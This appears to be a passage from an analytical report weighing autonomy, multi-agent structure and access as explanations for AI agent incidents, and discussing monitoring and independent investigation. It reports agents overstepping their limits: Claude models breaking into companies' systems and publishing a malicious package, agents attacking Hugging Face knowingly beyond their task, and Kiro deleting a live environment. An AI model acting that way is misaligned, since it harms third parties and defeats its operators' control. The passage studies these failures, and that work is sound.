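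However, hindsight favours this explanation almost automatically, because removing the right permission would always have prevented the harm. It is harder to tell whether anyone could have known beforehand which permission to remove, and what useful work would have been lost. The OpenAI agents, for example, needed the package store to get ordinary software.

Access also predicts severity only loosely, because the harm an agent does within the limits of its access depends partly on how it behaves. Kiro had enough power to delete a live environment, but the outage affected one service in one region. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an unintended internet connection during a test. According to TechTarget, it used the connection to search the code-sharing site GitHub for answers, whereas Claude models with a similar connection broke into companies' systems.

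A model's instructions and the software around it can greatly change that behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise systems outside its task. Running the model with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but the difference is large enough that any comparison of autonomy, structure and access should include it.

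Access is also hard to measure in the Hugging Face incident, because it grew as the agents shared discoveries. A measurement taken at the start would have suggested a minor risk, and one taken at the end would only describe what the agents had broken into. Structure and access are therefore not fully separate explanations, since the connections between agents helped create the access. A company that reviews each agent's permissions separately could miss what a group can obtain by pooling them.

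Whether an agent's action can be undone depends partly on how quickly people notice it. The hosting site removed Claude's malicious package in about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### Harm without a faulty agent

None of these incidents clearly shows several agents causing harm together without any one of them failing. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task. The San Francisco power cut comes closer because each waiting car followed a cautious rule, but the cars competed for human assistants rather than exchanging work. The compensation payments in Ma and colleagues' experiment fit the description exactly, but they took place in a simulated company.

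A well-documented public case of this kind would be valuable evidence for the structure claim. The lack of one here is only weak evidence against it, because public incident records rarely show how agents were connected.

### What selected cases can and cannot show

A single case can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. The Claude tests show that serious harm does not require several agents, and the mistaken advice at Amazon shows that an agent can contribute to a failure without acting.

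Like the incident counts, these cases include no figures on similar agents that caused no harm, so they cannot show how often excessive permissions or any other feature leads to failure.

These four cases also can't be used to rank the three explanations. In each, the agent carried out the harmful action without human approval. Autonomy therefore varied too little to explain why some cases were worse than others, though it may have contributed to all of them. Two cases also come from cybersecurity tests in which the developers had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something, so they are a poor guide to agents doing office work.

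The companies involved wrote much of the evidence, and their explanations can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR's investigation was more independent, but OpenAI set its dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

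Warning signs are also much easier to recognise afterwards. In Anthropic's largest search, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts, so an overseer who treated every such sign as an emergency would almost always have been wrong.

A fairer comparison would start with the agents rather than the incidents. A company could list every agent able to delete a live database in a given month, record its autonomy level and connections, and count the deletions, the near misses and the hours people spent checking.
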